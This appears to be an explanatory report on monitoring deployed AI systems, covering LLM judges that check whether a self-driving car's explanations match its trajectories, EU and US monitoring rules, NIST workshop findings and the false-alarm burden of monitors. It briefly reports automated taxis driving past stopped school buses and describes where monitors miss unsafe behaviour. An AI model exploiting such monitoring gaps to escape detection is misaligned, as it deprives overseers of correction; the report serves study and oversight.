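| Judge | F1, raw positions | F1, with lane information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.58 | 0.71 |
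| Jev 1.14 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

With lane information, the small Qwen3.5-4B did better than the much more capable Opus 5.5 did without it. The choice of judge made little difference when all four had only raw positions, but it mattered more once they had lane information. The researchers also adapted the prompt's instructions and examples to the new information, so the gain isn't due to the lane data alone. The estimates are rough because there were only 26 mismatches. The 95% confidence interval for the best monitor's recall runs from about 62% to 91%.

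Lane information did not help with other road users. Qwen3.5-4B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both sometimes flagged a car for accelerating slightly when its plan was to "keep distance". Neither model received the distance to the vehicle in front, which might have been growing. A second judge that lacks the same information as the first can't be relied on to correct it.

### Mismatches and unsafe trajectories

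People also judged whether each trajectory would be dangerous if the car followed it. Seven of the 26 mismatched trajectories were unsafe (27%), compared with two of the 74 that matched (3%), so a mismatch was a warning sign in these data. The best monitor flagged all seven unsafe mismatched trajectories.

However, it also flagged 18 safe trajectories, so only 28% of its alarms were for unsafe ones. It missed both unsafe trajectories that matched their explanations, because this kind of monitor only detects mismatches between a car's explanation and its actions.

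The link rests on only nine unsafe trajectories, and the 95% confidence interval for the share that were mismatched runs from about 45% to 94%. The researchers collected another 15 unsafe trajectories from hazardous scenes, and ten were mismatched. The best monitor flagged seven of the 15, no more than the same judge flagged when given raw positions.

The figures also leave out 50 pairs with unsound explanations, which people removed by hand and which contained another eight unsafe trajectories. A car on the road would need to reject unsound explanations automatically, and the researchers did not test a way to do this. One person labelled most of the data, and a second person independently checked ten pairs after the two had agreed on the criteria.

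Speed is another obstacle. Alpamayo can produce a new plan every 0.1 seconds, but the DeepSeek judge typically took 3.75 seconds and Qwen 30.5 when given lane information. Jev, which returns a probability for each score instead of writing text, took 0.10 seconds but had the lowest F1 score of the four judges. The researchers did not time Opus.

Because plans change so often, a car could wait for two mismatches in a row before reacting. On 92 pairs with enough history, waiting raised Qwen's precision from 0.58 to 0.88 but lowered its recall from 0.88 to 0.60. The car would brake for fewer false alarms but miss more real mismatches. Yu and colleagues ran all these tests on recorded plans, so they did not measure whether acting on the alarms would prevent a crash.

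## What do regulators require, and does monitoring work in production?

The European Union and the United States both require some companies to monitor AI systems after release, but let the companies choose how to find errors. Monitoring has found real faults in production. However, researchers have seldom tested it there, so they know little about how many failures it misses or how much harm it prevents.

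### The European Union's AI Act

Article 72 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, a legal category that includes AI used in hiring, critical infrastructure and many medical devices. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act · Article 72*, an unofficial guide, the provider (usually the company that developed the system) must monitor the system's performance, collect data on its real-world operation and use the results to manage its risks. The provider must also write a monitoring plan. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. Organisations that use the system, such as hospitals, have their own duties under Article 26.

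A company that sells an X-ray classifier to 50 hospitals could monitor it by having radiologists label a random sample of images each month, running a drift test or counting complaints from doctors. These methods would find very different shares of the errors, but Article 72 sets no minimum for the share they must find. The European Commission has proposed dropping the requirement for a standard monitoring plan and is preparing guidelines on monitoring.

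The EU postponed its obligations for high-risk AI systems in a regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 (text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). For stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or border control, the obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

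The start date for the monitoring duty is less clear. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists Articles 72 and 73 as applying to AI in some regulated products from 2 August 2026. One possible explanation is that the monitoring articles already apply, but the rules that make these products high-risk do not. In that case, manufacturers would have no duties under Article 72 until those rules apply.

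The Act affects cars much less. EU vehicle-approval laws cover them, and most of the Act, including Article 72, does not apply to them directly.

### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical AI as medical devices. Its general rules require manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. These rules help only if someone connects the harm to the device, which is difficult when the error is a missed diagnosis.

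The FDA has mostly made recommendations on monitoring a model's performance. Its January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is labelled "nonbinding" and "not for implementation". The head of the agency's device centre told MedTech Dive that the draft covers monitoring after release because models can become less accurate over time. She said the agency was reviewing comments before issuing a final version, which the FDA placed on the B-list of its planned guidance. The agency has also asked the public how to measure and manage the performance of AI devices, according to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*. This suggests it had not settled on a method.

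The FDA has gone further on changes to a model, by letting manufacturers get some changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Otherwise, manufacturers generally need a further review before they change an approved device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a manufacturer can make a change consistent with its plan without a new submission, provided the device remains safe and effective. The plan includes performance requirements. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises manufacturers to specify the data, tests and monitoring for each foreseeable change, and to make the change exactly as planned. The FDA's final guidance on these plans, from August 2025, is also nonbinding.

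For example, a plan for the X-ray classifier might allow the company to retrain it every year if the new version still finds at least 85% of collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain. A version that found only 80% would fail, even if its overall accuracy had improved. Of the US and EU rules, those for such plans come closest to requiring a particular test. But the company proposes the test, which checks a planned repair, so it could pass every year without discovering that the model misses some other type of case.

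### Crash reports for automated vehicles

The US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, relies on reports of harm. In 2021, its Standing General Order 2021-01 required companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The 30-second window is meant to include crashes in which the system may have handed control back to the driver just before impact.

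The order specifies which events companies must report, but not how they should look for model errors. It also leaves out dangerous behaviour that does not cause a crash. For example, when Waymo's taxis began driving past stopped school buses, there were no collisions to report.

### What practitioners told NIST

Companies will find little agreement on a standard method for monitoring deployed AI systems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) documents the difficulties, drawing on three online workshops and 87 papers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it as NIST AI 800-4. The workshops, held in April and May 2025, included 33 people from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 participants from a NIST consortium. These figures add up to 216, although the report gives the total as more than 250.

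Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements and excerpts from the papers by theme. The result shows what experts find difficult, but not how often each difficulty leads to a failure. The authors focused on generative AI, such as language models, but consider the ideas also relevant to other machine learning. They divide monitoring into six categories, shown here with hypothetical examples for the X-ray classifier.

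| Category | Question | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | It misses more fractures on images from a new scanner |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Results arrive an hour late |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs of high quality? | Doctors can't tell when to distrust a result |
| Security | Can the system withstand attacks and misuse? | Someone alters images to change the result |
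| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and other rules? | A hospital uses it on children without approval |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | One group of patients receives later diagnoses across the country |

Model assertions and drift tests mostly belong to the first category, where Rao and colleagues list five problems. They call two of these gaps, meaning areas that have received too little attention: a lack of tools for comparing models systematically, and the difficulty of setting baselines and thresholds. The other three are barriers, or known obstacles: missing ground truth (reliable correct answers), detecting drift and lower performance, and the work of tracking a system over a long period.

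Workshop participants complained that they lacked reliable answers about how to measure performance. One asked how to tell when a model has become stale, and another asked how intervening faster affects drift monitoring.

Monitoring can miss a gradual decline in accuracy if the team resets the baseline whenever it updates the model. Suppose an alarm sounds when accuracy falls three percentage points below the baseline. If each of five updates lowers accuracy by two points, accuracy falls by ten points without an alarm. Comparing every version with the original would reveal the decline.

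Even if accuracy could be measured perfectly, someone would still have to decide how large a drop should trigger action. Participants wanted guidance on these thresholds, and some were unsure what to do after detecting an anomaly.

### How much evidence comes from live use?

Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources and examined whether the people who propose monitoring methods have shown that the methods work. Of the 78 sources that present an approach or a tool, only nine report an evaluation in live production, while 24 report an offline or controlled evaluation and 45 report no formal evaluation.

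The result depends heavily on the type of source. The grey literature in the table consists mainly of vendors' websites and preprints.

| Evaluation | Academic publications | Grey literature |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 42 |
| Offline or controlled | 13 | 11 |
| Live production | 8 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 54 |

A third of the academic publications that present a method tested it in live production, compared with one of the 54 grey sources. The total of 45 therefore reflects how companies advertise their tools more than how researchers test theirs. It still matters to buyers, who may have little besides this advertising to rely on. Among vendors, Coralogix claims that over 4,000 teams use its product and Superwise reports monitoring more than 10 billion model outputs, but neither figure shows whether the monitoring finds failures.

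There is also little evidence on the systems in which an error can do the most immediate harm. Only one of the 94 sources covers models that run on edge devices, such as a computer inside a car. This is partly because the review left out methods that practitioners had neither developed nor used, which excludes much academic research on perception. No source describes monitoring the whole system, from incoming data to the effects on users.

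*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a separate review of 44 studies, similarly found many proposed designs and prototypes but fewer tests in realistic production settings. The reviewers often disagreed at first about which studies to include. At the full-text stage, their agreement was 0.28 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, so another team might have chosen a noticeably different set of studies.

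### What the live evaluations measured

Naveed and colleagues cite four of the nine live evaluations as examples. One covers models used in public policy, and another covers a data validation system at LinkedIn. The other two better illustrate what live evidence can show.

LinkedIn's AlerTiger learns how a model's inputs and output scores normally change over time, then alerts engineers to unusual changes. In 2023, Xu and colleagues reported that it had monitored most of the company's production models for over a year, and that fixing several problems it identified had led to significant gains in business measures. This is strong evidence by the standards of the field because it covers the alarm, the repair and the repair's effect. But engineers might have found some of the problems without AlerTiger, and its successes do not show how many problems it missed.

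The other evaluation tested Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which screen a language model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues reported that the classifiers raised the share of refused requests in real user traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. These figures measure the burden on ordinary users. To look for attacks the classifiers missed, the researchers had people spend an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to defeat an early version.

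Live traffic is good for measuring a monitor's false alarms, because most of it is harmless, but much worse for measuring missed failures, because nobody has a list of them. Naveed and colleagues suggest deliberately introducing faults, such as corrupted data or a broken connection between components, and checking whether the monitor detects and explains them. If engineers introduce 50 faults and the monitor detects 35, its recall is 70%, but only for those kinds of faults.

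In the reviewed evaluations, researchers mostly measured detection accuracy, data quality and speed, and rarely measured whether monitoring helped the staff or the people affected by the model's outputs.

### A thousand false alarms a day

An accurate monitor can still produce more alarms than a team can investigate. Suppose a model produces 100,000 outputs a day and 0.1% of them are wrong. The monitor catches 80% of the wrong outputs but also flags 1% of the correct ones.

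- The model makes 100 errors, and the monitor flags 80 of them.
- The other 99,900 outputs are correct, and the monitor flags 999 of them.

The team receives 1,079 alarms a day, of which only 7.4% are real. If each takes two minutes to check, checking them all takes 36 hours of staff time a day. The sepsis model's alerts had the same problem.

If the team has time to review only 200 alarms and picks them at random, it will find about 15 errors. The monitor's recall is still 80%, but the monitor and the team together find only 15% of the errors.

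A stricter threshold can therefore help the team find more errors. If it lowers recall to 60% and the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, the monitor flags 60 errors and about 100 correct outputs. The team can check all of these roughly 160 alarms and find the 60 errors, four times as many as before. A developer who compared the two settings by recall alone would choose the one with which this team finds fewer errors.

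Grouping related alarms would reduce the work further. If a broken scanner causes 300 of the alarms, an engineer may need to examine only a few of them. Naveed and colleagues list grouping as an open problem, along with reducing repeated and false alarms.

### How teams respond to alarms

Teams that get too many alerts often ignore some of them. Shankar and colleagues interviewed 18 machine learning engineers for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024). One engineer admitted ignoring most alerts and estimated that about 90% did not need immediate attention.

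This is a reasonable response if the engineer can recognise the other 10%. But people who receive many false alarms can become less sensitive to all alarms, which engineers call alert fatigue. Naveed and colleagues found complaints about alert quality or thresholds in 15 of their 94 sources. Practitioners blamed unsuitable measures and thresholds for false and badly prioritised alerts.

Difficulty finding which part of the system had caused a problem was a more common complaint than alert quality, and appeared in 31 sources. A lack of skills or unclear responsibilities appeared in 30. If the X-ray classifier suddenly flags twice as many fractures, a data engineer might suspect the model, the model's developers might suspect the scanner, and the hospital might assume that the supplier is investigating. An alarm has little effect until one of them has both the authority and the information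 to act.

The practitioner evidence in the review comes from eight interview studies with 126 participants, seven surveys with 720, two focus group studies, and the NIST workshops. It is not fully independent confirmation of NIST's findings because the NIST report is one of the review's 94 sources. Interviews and surveys can show which problems people notice, but not failures that teams never learn about.

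### Is imperfect monitoring better than none?

An imperfect monitor can help people find errors much faster. In the example above, people checking the original monitor's alarms find one real error for every 13.5 alarms, which takes 27 minutes. If they checked outputs at random, they would find one error in every 1,000 outputs, which would take about 33 hours.

Low recall also matters less when one fault causes many errors. Suppose a faulty software release causes 50 errors a day and the monitor has a 5% chance of flagging each one. If it flags errors independently, the chance that it flags at least one that day is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. One flag may be enough for engineers to discover the fault and correct every copy of the software. But the monitor would flag only two or three of the 50 errors on average, and a team could easily overlook them among 1,000 false alarms. The 92% figure may also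 be wrong, because the errors share a cause and so the chances of flagging them may not be independent.

Critics worry that monitoring creates false assurance. Participants in the NIST workshops mentioned the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data are easy to get. A hospital might track a model's response time and changes in its inputs, because software can measure both, without checking whether the model's diagnoses are right. One participant warned that organisations without enough AI experts could develop "blind spots and overconfidence".

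Participants noted that companies have little incentive to report incidents, and questioned whether outsiders can trust a company's own monitoring of its compliance. A legal duty to monitor could weaken the incentive to report further, because a company that searches harder may find more incidents it has to disclose.

The value of a monitor depends largely on whether it replaces another check. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of deteriorating in a given quarter, and that an audit in which people label a random sample would detect the decline 90% of the time, while an automatic monitor would detect it 60% of the time. The 60% figure is within the wide range that label-free methods achieved in tests.

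| Checks in use | Chance of an unnoticed decline |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Monitor only | 4% |
| Audit only | 1% |
| Both, if they miss failures independently | 0.4% |

Adding the monitor to the audit reduces the risk by more than half. If the company stops the audit because the monitor has raised no alerts, the risk rises from 1% to 4%. Even so, the company would probably feel safer, because it would receive a report every day instead of once a quarter.
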